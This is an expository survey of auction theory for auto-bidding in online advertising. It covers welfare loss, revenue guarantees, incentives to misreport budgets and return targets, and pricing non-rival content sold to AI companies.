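### How much value the auctions can lose

When auto-bidders pay more than an impression is worth to their advertisers, it can go to an advertiser that values it less than a rival does. Researchers measure the damage with liquid welfare, the most that advertisers could pay for what they received without breaking their limits. If advertiser i has budget Bᵢ, return target τᵢ and total value Vᵢ, then

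liquid welfare = Σ min{Bᵢ, Vᵢ/τᵢ}.

An advertiser with τ = 2 that gets $100 of value contributes $50 to liquid welfare, or $30 if that is its whole budget. The platform's revenue can't exceed liquid welfare, and the two are equal if every advertiser spends as much as its budget and target allow.

The price of anarchy is the highest possible liquid welfare divided by the liquid welfare in the worst equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of bids in which no auto-bidder can get more value by changing its bids while staying within its limits. For second-price auctions, the price of anarchy is 2, which means the worst equilibrium achieves half the highest possible liquid welfare.

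An example adapted from Deng and colleagues comes close to this bound. Advertiser A values one impression at $1 and another at $0.10. Advertiser B values only the second, at $1. Both have τ = 1. If A uses a multiplier of 11 and B uses 1, A bids $11 and $1.10, and B bids $1 for the second impression. A wins both, paying nothing for the first, which has no other bidder, and $1 for the second, so it gets $1.10 of value for $1. B would have to pay $1.10 to win the second impression, which would break its target. Welfare is $1.10, but it would have been $2 if B had won the second impression. As A's value for that impression shrinks toward zero, the ratio of optimal to actual welfare approaches 2.

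Deng and colleagues give a short proof that the loss can't be larger. The case shown here has τ = 1 and no budgets. An impression counts as misplaced if it goes to an advertiser other than the one that values it most.

1. No auto-bidder has a reason to use a multiplier below 1. It never pays more than it bids, so it would spend less than the value it received and could afford to bid more.
2. The winner of a misplaced impression therefore pays at least what the impression is worth to the advertiser that values it most. Total payments are at least as large as the value the misplaced impressions could have produced.
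3. The return targets keep total payments at or below the total value delivered. The value delivered is therefore at least what the misplaced impressions could have produced.
4. It is also at least the value of the correctly placed impressions. These two amounts add up to the maximum, so the auctions deliver at least half of it.

The proof assumes only that auto-bidders meet their targets and avoid multipliers below 1. It doesn't require an equilibrium, which bids may never reach in practice because values keep changing.

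A and B also have a good equilibrium. If A's multiplier is 5 and B's is 20, B wins the second impression for $0.50 and welfare is $2. A would have to pay $20 to win it. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that steering auto-bidders toward outcomes like this is hard in general. The result covers equilibria in which each auto-bidder raises its multiplier until it reaches its return target or a fixed cap. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find one whose welfare is within a factor smaller than 2 of the best, or one whose revenue is within any constant factor of the best.

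Switching to first-price auctions helps only if auto-bidders use a single multiplier. To win the second impression, A would then need a multiplier above 10, which would make it pay more than $10 for the first impression. It can't afford this, so B wins. But if A can choose each bid separately, it can bid a cent for the first impression and $1.05 for the second, which leads to the bad outcome again. Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth (2022) proved in *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding* that when bidders can choose each bid separately, the price of anarchy of first-price auctions is exactly 2. They also showed that, under mild conditions on prices, no auction in which the highest bidder always wins can do better.

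### Boosts, reserves and lotteries

A platform that knows something about advertisers' values can recover part of the loss. The table shows the share of maximum liquid welfare that different designs guarantee when advertisers have return targets but no budgets.

| Design | What the platform needs to know | Guaranteed share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second-price auction | Bids | 50% |
| Second-price auction with boosts equal to each bidder's value | Bids and exact values | 67% |
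| Second-price auction with reserves of at least 80% of each bidder's value | Bids and approximate values | 83% |
| Second-price auction with such reserves and matching boosts | Bids and approximate values | 90% |
| Randomized first-price auction with two bidders | Bids | 56% |

A boost is an amount the platform adds to a bid when it ranks the bidders. Deng and colleagues set it at c times the bidder's value and subtract the winner's boost from its payment. This guarantees a share of (c + 1)/(c + 2). With c = 1, B's bid of $1 for the second impression counts as $2. To beat it, A would have to pay $2 minus its own boost of $0.10, or $1.90. A's total value is only $1.10, so it can't afford that and B wins.

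The guarantee approaches 100% as c grows, but revenue approaches zero because the boosts are subtracted from the payments. If A bids $0.50 for the second impression, B pays $0.50 without boosts and nothing with c = 1. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, a well-chosen c raised both welfare and revenue.

A reserve is a price floor, here a separate one for each bidder. It limits overbidding by reducing the bargains that offset its losses. If A has to pay at least $0.80 for the first impression, it has only $0.20 of slack, which doesn't cover the $0.90 it would lose on the second. Aggarwal and colleagues report that if the platform's estimate of each value is always between γ times the value and the value itself, reserves set at these estimates lower the price of anarchy to 2 − γ, and reserves and boosts together lower it to 2/(1 + γ). These results require that the platform never overestimate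 a value, because a reserve above the value can prevent a sale. Liaw and colleagues add that the platform may not have the values at all if another company runs the auto-bidder.

Liaw and colleagues propose a lottery that uses only the bids. With two bidders, a bid that is much higher than the other wins outright. If the bids are close, each has a chance of winning that depends on their ratio, and the winner pays its bid. The price of anarchy is then at most 1.8. But the benefit of randomizing disappears as the number of bidders grows. With ten bidders, no auction in the broad class they consider can guarantee more than about 58% of the maximum, and this limit approaches 50% as more bidders join.

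All these figures describe the worst case. Aggarwal and colleagues also report simulations with artificial data in which first-price auctions gave the highest welfare and profit, followed by GSP and then VCG. The ranking held when auto-bidders used different multipliers for different groups of impressions, although first-price auctions had a smaller lead.

### What the seller earns

In theory, a platform that knows either value maximizers' values or their return targets can collect the whole maximum liquid welfare as revenue, which it can't do with surplus maximizers. In practice, it may know neither and face a mix of the two kinds of buyer.

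Jiang and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantee of Anonymous Pricing for Mixed Bidders*, studied how much a seller of one item can earn from such a mixture by posting a single take-it-or-leave-it price. They proved that the best such price always earns at least 1/e, or about 37%, of what the best possible mechanism would earn. In some cases it earns no more than about 38%, so there is little room to improve the guarantee.

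They also found that competition can reduce revenue. In their example, two value maximizers with τ = 1 have values spread evenly between 0.625 and 1, and the seller posts a price of 0.833. Each buyer accepts if the item is worth at least 0.667 to it, because its purchases are then worth 0.833 on average. The item goes unsold about 1% of the time, and average revenue is 0.8230. If the seller instead runs a first-price auction with a minimum bid of 0.833, the buyers spend some of their surplus on high-value items outbidding each other, which leaves less to cover overpaying for low-value ones. They now bid only if the item is worth at least 0.731, so it goes unsold about 8% of the time and revenue falls to 0.8195. The drop is small, but adding an auction to a posted price never lowers revenue when the buyers are surplus maximizers.

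*Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for buyers with budgets instead of return targets. Each buyer scales down its values until its spending fits its budget, then bids the scaled values. Each good goes to the highest bids at one price per unit. The seller earns at least half of what it could get by charging every buyer a different price, and at least a quarter if buyers arrive over time.

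In one of their examples, a divisible good is worth $10 to a buyer with a $6 budget and $4 to a buyer with a $4 budget. With separate prices, the seller could charge the first buyer $6 for 60% of the good and the second buyer $1.60 for the rest, for a total of $7.60. With a single price, the first buyer gets the whole good for $6.

### Does the model fit advertisers?

A company might pay $7 for something worth $6 because of how it divides labor, according to an informal explanation that Aggarwal and colleagues mention. Management wants profit but can't check every purchase, so it tells the marketing department to get as many sales as possible within a clear limit. Aggarwal and colleagues also cite evidence that some buyers in online ad markets behave as if they had a minimum return, although that study assumed the buyers otherwise maximized surplus.

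Advertisers may also use return targets because they distrust the platform. A 2023 paper by Perlroth and Mehta considers a platform that can change its auction rules after it sees the bids, for example by raising reserve prices. In that setting, even an advertiser that wants profit does better with a return target than with an auto-bidder that maximizes surplus.

A possible compromise is to maximize value minus λ times payment, with λ between 0 and 1. The buyer in the three-impression example would still take the second impression at λ = 0.8, since 6 − 0.8 × 7 is positive, but not at λ = 0.9. Other researchers apply the return target to each purchase separately, so one purchase cannot subsidize another. GSP is then truthful for value maximizers, but products such as target CPA apply the target only to the average.

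Google's software has also moved away from the model in one respect. A value maximizer whose budget runs out before its return falls to the target should buy the impressions with the most value per dollar, and so beat the target. On August 17, 2026, Google began rolling out a change for campaigns in this position. According to Search Engine Land, campaigns that had consistently beaten their targets would start to bid toward the target. In *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs*, Rijo (2026) criticizes the change for pulling a 400% return back toward a 200% target. If a campaign spends a fixed budget of $1,000 either way, a drop from 400% to 200% would cut the value it gets from $4,000 to $2,000.

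Google says it made the change so that results would be more predictable, especially when an advertiser raises its budget. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* advises advertisers to update their targets if they want to keep their current returns, and offers a tool for doing so. For these campaigns, the target now works more like an instruction about how much to pay than a minimum return. An advertiser that would accept a 200% return but can get 400% therefore has a reason to enter a target above 200%.

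## Whether advertisers gain by misstating their targets

Google's change gave some advertisers a reason to enter a higher return target than they need. But entering a false budget or target can benefit an advertiser even when the auto-bidder follows it exactly and every auction is a second-price auction. The proof that honest bids are best assumes that rival bids stay fixed. A new budget or target alters one auto-bidder's bids in many auctions, rival auto-bidders respond, and prices change in all of those auctions.

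### A game in two stages

*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) models this as a two-stage game. First, each advertiser reports a budget or a return target to its auto-bidder. Then the auto-bidders bid within these limits until they reach an equilibrium. The advertisers are value maximizers, and any outcome that breaks an advertiser's true limit is infinitely bad for it.

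An auction rule has auto-bidding incentive compatibility if an advertiser cannot gain by misstating its budget or target to its auto-bidder. Let V(B′; B) be the value that an advertiser with a true budget of B gets by reporting B′. The rule must satisfy

V(B; B) ≥ V(B′; B)

for every true budget, every report and every equilibrium, and the same must hold for targets. This is a strict test when a report can lead to several equilibria, because the worst one after an honest report has to be at least as good as the best one after a false report.

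An advertiser that overstates what it can afford risks breaking its true limit, so the false reports that matter are those in which it understates what it can afford, by giving a lower budget or a higher return target. If prices were fixed, understating could never help the advertiser, because it would only rule out purchases.

### A budget of $20 reported as $10

Alimohammadi and colleagues give an example with two advertisers and four queries, each a search with one ad space. Advertiser 1 has a budget of $20 and advertiser 2 has a budget of $49.

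| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value to advertiser 1 | $2.10 | $40 | $30 | $20 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | $1 | $20 | $25 | $100 |
| Ratio of the two values | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Each auto-bidder uses a single bid multiplier of at most 1. As advertiser 1's multiplier rises relative to advertiser 2's, advertiser 1 wins the queries in order from left to right. The table shows three equilibria.

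| Advertiser 1's report | Multipliers of advertisers 1 and 2 | Advertiser 1 wins | Advertiser 1 pays | Advertiser 2 wins | Advertiser 2 pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 (honest) | 0.70 and 0.91 | Queries 1 and 2, worth $42.10 | $19.11 | Queries 3 and 4 | $35 |
| $10 (false) | 1.00 and 0.22 | Queries 1 to 3, worth $72.10 | $10 | Query 4 | $20 |
| $20 (honest) | 1.00 and 0.43 | Queries 1 to 3, worth $72.10 | $20 | Query 4 | $20 |

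In the first row, neither auto-bidder can afford another query. Adding query 3 would raise advertiser 1's bill to $41.86, and adding query 2 would raise advertiser 2's bill to $63.

If advertiser 1 reports $10, it wins an extra query and pays about half as much. Its multiplier is now 1, so advertiser 2 would have to pay $50 for queries 3 and 4, a dollar more than its budget. Advertiser 2 therefore wins only query 4, which takes a multiplier just above 0.2. Advertiser 2's bids set the prices that advertiser 1 pays, so when advertiser 2's multiplier falls from 0.91 to 0.22, every query becomes about three-quarters cheaper for advertiser 1.

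The smaller budget leads to a higher multiplier because the old division of the queries is no longer stable. For advertiser 1 to win only queries 1 and 2 with $10, advertiser 2's multiplier would have to be at most 0.48, and advertiser 1's would have to be below 0.40 for it to lose query 3. But then queries 2, 3 and 4 would cost advertiser 2 less than $36, so it would outbid advertiser 1 for query 2. If advertiser 1 won only query 1, its multiplier would have to be below 0.5, and advertiser 2 could buy all four queries for about $46. In the only stable division left, advertiser 1 wins three queries.

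The last row of the table shows that advertiser 1 could also have won three queries with an honest report. It might even have paid only $10 for them, because the multipliers in the second row are also an equilibrium when the reported budget is $20. The false report therefore helps advertiser 1 only by ruling out the bad outcome, and only if an honest report would have led to it.

The example also depends on how the auto-bidders are allowed to bid. Without the cap on multipliers, advertiser 2 could bid 21 times its values, and advertiser 1 might then win nothing whether it reported $10 or $20. If advertiser 2 could bid on each query separately, in the first row it would also buy query 1, for another $1.47. A single multiplier is close to optimal in a second-price auction with many small purchases, but it is less close with only four.

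### The general result

To avoid such complications, Alimohammadi and colleagues also study a market with so many queries that each one is negligible. With two advertisers, advertiser 1 wins every query for which the ratio of the two values is above some cutoff r. This cutoff equals advertiser 2's multiplier divided by advertiser 1's. Let F(r) be the total value to advertiser 2 of the queries above the cutoff, and G(r) the total value to advertiser 1 of those below it. Advertiser 1 pays advertiser 2's multiplier times F(r), and advertiser 2 pays advertiser 1's multiplier times G(r). If both spend their whole budgets, B₁ and B₂, dividing one bill by the other gives

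B₁/B₂ = r × F(r)/G(r).

A larger B₁ lowers the cutoff, so that advertiser 1 wins more queries, if the right side falls as r rises. But the right side can also rise with r. When the cutoff rises, advertiser 1 wins fewer queries, which lowers its bill relative to advertiser 2's, but it pays relatively more for each, which raises it. If few queries have ratios near the cutoff, the effect on prices is stronger and the right side rises with r. A larger budget can then leave advertiser 1 with fewer queries. Whenever this happens, there is also another equilibrium in which a larger budget wins more queries.

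Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that the problem isn't specific to second-price auctions. If at least two advertisers have budgets, or at least two have return targets, no auction that is truthful for surplus maximizers has auto-bidding incentive compatibility if it meets three conditions:

- Some advertiser always wins the query.
- Multiplying all bids by the same number doesn't change anyone's chance of winning.
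- The rule treats all advertisers alike.

The theorem covers auctions that pick the winner partly at random, but not auctions with reserve prices, which can leave a query unsold. For each auction it covers, some values and limits let an advertiser gain from a false report, but the theorem doesn't show that false reports usually help. In the model with two advertisers, values that let an advertiser gain by misstating its budget also let it gain by misstating its target.

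### First-price auctions

Switching to first-price auctions makes no difference if auto-bidders can choose each bid separately, because an auto-bidder can bid just above its strongest rival and pay about what it would in a second-price auction. In the market with many small queries, the two formats produce the same winners, the same payments and the same incentives for advertisers to misstate their targets.

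But if each auto-bidder must use a single multiplier, the first-price auction has auto-bidding incentive compatibility. The proof builds on an earlier result that such a market has only one equilibrium, in which all the multipliers are as high as the advertisers' limits allow. If advertiser 1 reports a larger budget, the old multipliers still keep everyone within their limits, so the new ones are at least as high. The other advertisers were already at their limits or at the highest multiplier allowed, and prices haven't fallen, so they can't win more. Only advertiser 1 can gain queries, so it can't gain by reporting a smaller budget.

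*Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Li and Tang, 2022) gives an even simpler reason for return targets. A winner that pays its own bid gets the same return on every purchase, so an auto-bidder with a return target of τ can bid its value divided by τ, whatever its rivals do. An advertiser that also wants to save money could still gain by overstating its target and winning the same queries for less, though this incentive weakens as more competitors enter.

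The single multiplier wastes money, and advertisers can avoid this by splitting their campaigns. In a constructed example, an advertiser with an $11 budget values two queries at $10 each, and its rival bids $9 for one and $1 for the other. With one campaign, the advertiser has to bid more than $9 on both queries to win both, which would cost over $18. With two campaigns with budgets of $9.50 and $1.50, it wins both for a little over $10. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge the problem but leave it out of their model.

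Li and Tang use a similar point to explain a decision by Google, though they call the explanation a guess. In November 2021, Google's AdSense program moved ads for content, video and games to first-price auctions but kept second-price auctions for search and shopping. In their account, search advertisers know which keywords they buy and can set a separate target for each, which makes a first-price auction easier to manipulate. Advertisers on content pages know much less about how one impression differs from another.

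### When competition is close

Advertisers may also have no incentive to misstate their targets even if the auction is unchanged. Alimohammadi and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this with two advertisers, in both auction formats. The condition is roughly that the queries can be ordered so that advertiser 2's values never fall and the ratio of advertiser 1's values to advertiser 2's rises at a constant or slowing rate. The two advertisers then tend to want the same queries. Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that advertisers have less reason to misstate their limits when competition is intense on every query.

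They state the condition for both budgets and targets, but their proof works through only the budget equation. A constructed example shows that the condition isn't enough for targets. Suppose every query is worth $1 to advertiser 2 and an amount spread evenly between $1 and $4 to advertiser 1. Advertiser 2 can spend up to $1 per dollar of value, and advertiser 1 can spend up to $0.44, a return target of about 2.3. There are two equilibria in which both spend as much as their targets allow, and advertiser 1 wins 79% of the queries in one and 51% in the other. If advertiser 1 reports $0.43 instead, these shares become 88% and 35%.

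The false report thus makes the good outcome better and the bad one worse. The good outcome is also unstable, because a small disturbance moves the auto-bidders away from it if they keep adjusting their bids in turn. The example fails the strict definition of honesty, but it gives a real advertiser little reason to lie.

### Evidence from simulated markets

Li and Tang looked for profitable false reports in second-price auctions where every advertiser has a return target and every auto-bidder uses one multiplier. They found one in a randomly generated market with five advertisers and ten goods, each of which the advertisers could share. The paper names the advertisers after colors. Orange, which at first won only part of one good, cut its allowed cost per unit of value by 5% and ended up with more value than before. It happened in several steps:

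1. Orange lowered its bids to meet its new target. Green shared the good with Orange and couldn't afford all of it, so Green lowered its bids too, and then so did Purple.
2. These three set some of the prices that Blue paid. Blue now had money to spare and raised its bids.
3. Blue's higher bids raised the prices of other goods that Green and Purple were winning. To stay within their targets, Purple gave up part of a second good to Green, and Green gave up part of the first good to Orange.
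4. Blue then took some of the second good from Green, and Green took back some of the first good from Orange, but less than Orange had gained.

Li and Tang say that such cases aren't hard to find, but aren't frequent either.

They also used bidding data from a large advertising platform, with 85,596 advertisers, about 3.1 million goods and about 15 million nonzero values. They grouped the advertisers into 20 levels by the value they won and picked three from each. For each of these 60, they raised or lowered the target, which is the allowed cost per unit of value, by 2% or 4% and computed a new equilibrium. At least one advertiser won more value after a 2% cut. A quarter of the advertisers could gain or lose more than 15% of their value from a 4% change. The largest gain was 45% and the largest loss was 46%.

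The study uses real values but simulates the responses. Li and Tang let an algorithm adjust the multipliers until the results for the top advertisers had roughly settled, and they computed only one equilibrium per market. The platform had also filtered out weaker bidders before each auction, and in practice a change in bids would change which bidders pass the filter. The study therefore shows that advertisers could gain from false reports in a market of realistic size. It doesn't show how often they would gain, or whether any advertiser makes such reports.

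An advertiser might also struggle to tell whether a false report had worked. In another test, Li and Tang randomly raised or lowered every advertiser's allowed cost by 1%, ten times. Among the top 4,000 advertisers, the value won changed by more than 20% in about 3% of cases. Noise in the platform's predictions could have a similar effect, so a jump in results after an advertiser changes its target may not be caused by the change.

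### Comparing worst with worst and best with best

The strict definition counts some false reports as profitable even though the gain comes entirely from which equilibrium the auto-bidders happen to reach. In the four-query example, an advertiser with a true budget of $20 can win two queries by reporting $20 and three by reporting $19.99.

Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, propose two weaker definitions:

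- A rule is risk-averse incentive-compatible if the worst equilibrium after an honest report is at least as good for the advertiser as the worst equilibrium after any false report.
- A rule is optimistic incentive-compatible if the same holds for the best equilibria.

Liaw and Zhu consider only false reports in which an advertiser understates what it can afford. They prove that second-price auctions meet both definitions when advertisers have return targets. The result holds for any number of advertisers if auto-bidders can choose each bid separately, and for two advertisers if each auto-bidder uses one multiplier. They leave budgets and other auction formats open, but the results above can fill some of these gaps.

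| Auction | Strict | Risk-averse | Optimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second-price, return targets | No | Yes, in the cases proved | Yes, in the cases proved |
| Second-price, budgets, one multiplier of at most 1 | No | No | Holds in the four-query example |
| First-price, one multiplier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First-price, separate bids | No | Open | Open |

The four-query example fails the risk-averse test because advertiser 1 gets at least three queries by reporting $10 but might get only two by reporting $20. It passes the optimistic test because the advertiser's best outcome is three queries with either report. Without a cap on multipliers, both tests are nearly uninformative about budgets because, as Liaw and Zhu note, an advertiser may win everything or nothing regardless of its report.

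The value an advertiser gets can depend heavily on which equilibrium the market reaches, at least in small markets. Li and Tang simulated markets with 10 advertisers and 14 goods and compared each advertiser's best and worst equilibria. Among advertisers that could win anything, more than half would get at least 20% less value in the worst equilibrium than in the best, and more than a quarter would get at least 80% less. In markets with 50 advertisers, the gaps narrowed as the number of goods grew from 100 to 300, but large gaps remained common.

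The new definitions deal with the awkward feature because they compare like with like and let an advertiser rank its possible reports. They are less helpful to an advertiser whose results fall between the extremes, as another example from Alimohammadi and colleagues shows. Three queries are worth $40, $30 and $20 to advertiser 1 and $10, $13 and $100 to advertiser 2. Advertiser 1 can spend up to $0.60 per dollar of value, and advertiser 2 up to $0.70. In one equilibrium, advertiser 1 wins only the first query. If it reports $0.40, that equilibrium disappears, and Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that advertiser 1 must win the first two queries.

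Their proof assumes that all multipliers are at least 1. Liaw and Zhu also allow lower bids, as long as an auto-bidder bids at least its value times the reported limit. Under that assumption, advertiser 1 might win nothing with either report, for example if it bids 0.6 times its values and advertiser 2 bids three times its own. With either report, it can win at most the first two queries. The example therefore passes both weaker tests, although an advertiser that keeps winning only the first query may still gain by misstating its target.

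The proof for separate bids relies on even more extreme behavior. Liaw and Zhu construct equilibria in which the winner of a query bids an infinite amount, so that no rival can win it. This doesn't raise the winner's price, because in a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid. But auto-bidders that adjust their bids gradually, like those in Li and Tang's simulations, may never approach such an equilibrium. To know whether it would gain from a false report, an advertiser would have to know which equilibrium it is in now and where the market would move next, and neither definition covers that.

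### Auctions designed for honest limits

In *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising*, Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2023) design a new auction for advertisers who report both a budget and a return target, rather than testing an existing one. They assume that the platform knows what each impression is worth to each advertiser, so these two limits are the only private information. Their auction is fully truthful, meaning that an honest report is best for each advertiser whatever the others report.

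An auction in which advertisers cannot gain by misstating their budgets or return targets has to meet two requirements. First, an advertiser must never win less value by reporting a larger budget, or more value by reporting a higher return target. Second, if an advertiser wins extra value by overstating its budget or understating its return target, the payment must exceed its true budget or violate its true return target. If any payment rule can make truthful reporting optimal for a given allocation rule, then charging each advertiser the smaller of its reported budget and its total value divided by its reported return target also does so. This amount is the advertiser's contribution to liquid welfare at its reported limits.

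The auction first gives each item to the advertiser with the highest score. An advertiser's score is its value for the item times a factor that never increases as its return target rises. For each item an advertiser wins, the platform calculates the highest return target at which the advertiser would still have won it. The platform then looks for the advertiser's critical target, the highest target at which the items the advertiser would still win are worth enough to use up its budget. If the critical target is at least as high as the reported one, the advertiser keeps only the items it would win at the critical target.

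In a constructed example, an advertiser has a budget of $8 and a return target of 1.5. It values three items at $12 each and would win the first at a return target of up to 4, the second at up to 3 and the third at up to 2.

| Reported budget | Critical target | Items won | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3 | 4 | First | $3 |
| $8 (honest) | 3 | First and second | $8 |
| $18 | 2 | All three | $18 |

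The advertiser loses an item it could have afforded if it reports $3, and gains an item but pays more than its true budget if it reports $18. If it reports honestly, the third item goes unsold even though the advertiser had the highest score for it. Xing and colleagues accept such waste to keep the rule simple and suggest offering unsold items again.

In Xing and colleagues' simulations with artificial data, the auction generally earned more than 90% of the revenue of a benchmark that ignores the problem of false reports. It also earned more than first-price and second-price auctions in which bidders adjusted their reported targets to their own advantage. But the researchers tuned the scoring factors to each simulated market. When the bidders differed in their values and limits, factors that worked well for 200 items did poorly for 1,000 or 1,600, and vice versa. A platform would therefore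 need a good forecast of supply before the campaigns began.

Liaw and Zhu mention a more recent alternative from 2024, the coupled first-price auction, which was designed to be auto-bidding incentive compatible over many rounds.

As with boosts and reserves, a platform that doesn't run the auto-bidders may not know the values it needs. Honest reporting in Xing and colleagues' auction also depends on advertisers not caring how much they spend within their limits. The auction charges them as much as their reported limits allow, so an advertiser that would rather keep some of the money has a reason to report a smaller budget or a higher return target.

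## Whether content that can be copied has anything to auction

An ad space can show only one ad at a time, but any number of AI companies can copy the same article. Economists call a good non-rival if one buyer can use it without leaving less for another. AI companies can also often take an article without paying, which an advertiser can't do with an ad space. A second-price auction relies on scarcity to produce a price. It also relies on the seller being able to exclude anyone who doesn't pay, which gives buyers a reason to pay that price.

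### Five buyers for one article

In a hypothetical example, five AI companies value an article at 10, 8, 5, 3 and 1 cents. If the publisher sells one exclusive copy in a second-price auction, the 10-cent company wins and pays 8 cents. If it sells two copies, the VCG mechanism charges each winner 5 cents, because each winner keeps the 5-cent company from getting a copy. With any number of copies, each winner pays the highest losing bid.

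| Copies for sale | Truthful price per copy | Revenue | Total value to the winners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 cents | 8 cents | 10 cents |
| 2 | 5 cents | 10 cents | 18 cents |
| 3 | 3 cents | 9 cents | 23 cents |
| 4 | 1 cent | 4 cents | 26 cents |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 27 cents |

With five copies there is no losing bid, so the price is zero. *A Survey on Data Pricing* (2020) gives the same result for digital products in general. Bidding honestly is still a best strategy, but so is every other bid. The 10-cent company gets its free copy even if it bids nothing, so the publisher can no longer learn from the bids what the article is worth to anyone.

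At a posted price of 8 cents, two companies buy and the publisher earns 16 cents, more than in any row of the table. A posted price is also truthful, since a surplus maximizer does best by buying whenever the article is worth at least the price. An auction of five copies with a floor of 8 cents would earn the same 16 cents, but only because the floor would set the price.

Truthful pricing therefore doesn't need scarcity. But without scarcity, the second-price rule no longer produces a price above zero, so the publisher in the example has to determine in some other way that 8 cents is the right amount to charge.

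The posted price also excludes three companies that value the article at 9 cents in total, although serving them would cost almost nothing. Giving the article to everyone for free would create the most value but earn the publisher nothing, so if the article cost 12 cents to write, the publisher would lose that money. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off as the core of US intellectual property law. Exclusive rights give people a reason to create, but they raise costs for readers and for later creators who want to build on the work.

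### The argument that there is no slot

Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah (2026), in *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI*, argue that auctions suit advertising but not the sale of content to AI companies. Their argument has four steps:

1. Search ad auctions are efficient because positions are scarce. Each search produces one sponsored position, and bidding settles who should get it.
2. An AI crawler can fetch any page independently of other crawlers.
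3. When one crawler gets a page, it doesn't displace another buyer.
4. There is therefore no slot to auction, and the efficiency case for auctions doesn't carry over.

Search pages often have several sponsored positions, but the argument still holds as long as more advertisers want them than can have them. The claim about displacement is more open to question. It is true of copying, but an AI company may find an article less valuable if rival chatbots can use it too, in which case one company's purchase reduces its value to the others.

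The conclusion seems right about efficiency. In the five-company example, all five should get the article, so there is no need for an auction to choose among them. But sellers also use auctions to find out what buyers will pay, and the argument doesn't address that. Archer and colleagues would handle this with posted prices that software learns from past purchases. They think bulk licensing, such as Google's reported $60 million deal with Reddit, works for large parties but can't reach the many small publishers. They also think it charges the same rate for valuable technical documentation as for routine news.

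### Auctions with unlimited copies

A publisher that doesn't know which price to post could ask for bids and then charge everyone the single price that earns the most. This auction isn't truthful, because a company can gain by bidding less than the content is worth to it. If all five companies bid honestly, the price is 8 cents. If the company that values the content at 8 cents bids 5 cents instead, the price that earns the most on the reported bids falls to 5 cents, and the company gains 3 cents.

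Computer scientists who study auctions of digital goods avoid the problem by computing each bidder's price only from the other bidders' bids. *Optimal Bi-Valued Auctions* (2011) calls such an auction bid-independent. A bidder gets a copy if its bid is at least its price. The proof from the second-price auction then applies, because the bidder again can't influence its price.

The most obvious design offers each company the price that would earn the most from all the others, but it can earn far less than a single price for everyone. Suppose that 10 companies value an article at 10 cents and 90 value it at 1 cent. A single price of either 10 cents or 1 cent would earn 100 cents. When the auction sets the price for a 10-cent company, the other 99 companies would pay a total of 90 cents at the high price and 99 cents at the low one, so it offers the company a price of 1 cent. When it sets the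 price for a 1-cent company, the others would pay 100 cents at the high price and 99 cents at the low one, so it offers a price of 10 cents and the company declines. The publisher earns 1 cent from each of the 10 high bidders, for a total of 10 cents.

Goldberg, Hartline and Wright proposed a better design in 2001, the random sampling auction. It works as follows:

1. Every company submits a sealed bid.
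2. The operator flips a coin for each company to divide them into two groups.
3. For each group, the operator finds the single price that would earn the most from that group's bids.
4. The operator offers each group the price found in the other group. Every company that bid at least that much gets a copy and pays that price.

Suppose the coin flips put the companies with values of 10, 8 and 3 cents in one group and those with values of 5 and 1 cents in the other. The best price is 8 cents for the first group and 5 cents for the second. When the operator swaps the prices, the 10-cent and 8-cent companies each pay 5 cents and nobody in the other group buys, so revenue is 10 cents. Across all possible splits, average revenue is about 7.9 cents if the operator settles ties in favor of the lower price. That is roughly half what the publisher would earn if it knew to post 8 cents.

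Researchers call an auction competitive if its revenue is always within a constant factor of what the best single price would earn. For digital goods, they usually use the revenue from the best price at which at least two buyers purchase, because no truthful auction can reliably collect a high value that only one bidder has. Alaei, Malekian and Srinivasan (2013), in *On Random Sampling Auctions for Digital Goods*, proved that random sampling earns at least 1/4 of this benchmark when six or more bids reach the best price, and at least 1/4.68, or about 21%, when fewer do. The earlier guarantee was 1/15. These guarantees cover the worst case and require no advance knowledge of how buyers' values are distributed.

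A publisher could also use this approach and cap the number of copies. According to *Optimal Competitive Auctions* (2014), a seller can convert any auction for unlimited copies into one for a limited number with the same guarantee, measured against the best price that sells no more copies than the cap.

So a seller can run a truthful auction for a non-rival good and earn money from it. But these auctions earn money only by refusing copies to some companies that want them, which causes the same waste as a posted price. In the split above, the 5-cent company goes without an article that would cost the publisher nothing to supply. The auctions provide a way to find a price, but they don't refute Archer and colleagues' efficiency argument. They also need several companies that want the same article.

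### Exclusive sale

A publisher can make an article scarce by promising to sell it only once. Han, Esmaeili and colleagues study this kind of sale for content that AI systems retrieve when they answer questions, in *Data Auctions for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025). Their two reasons for selling only once are that the seller knows which buyer had the data if sensitive data leaks, and that buyers may pay more for data their competitors can't get.

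Han and colleagues model a seller who divides a database among several AI companies, giving each item to at most one of them. An item covers a topic for a company if its content is close enough to that topic, so one article can cover several topics. The value of a set of items to a company is the share of relevant topics the set covers, weighted by importance, times the amount that full coverage is worth to the company. They assume the seller can estimate everything except the worth of full coverage, which each company reports as its bid.

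If a seller chose the division that creates the most value and charged VCG payments, buyers would have no incentive to misreport their values. But Han and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can always find that division, even with two buyers, unless P = NP. Sellers would have to use approximate methods, which tend to violate Myerson's condition that a bidder must not receive less when it bids more.

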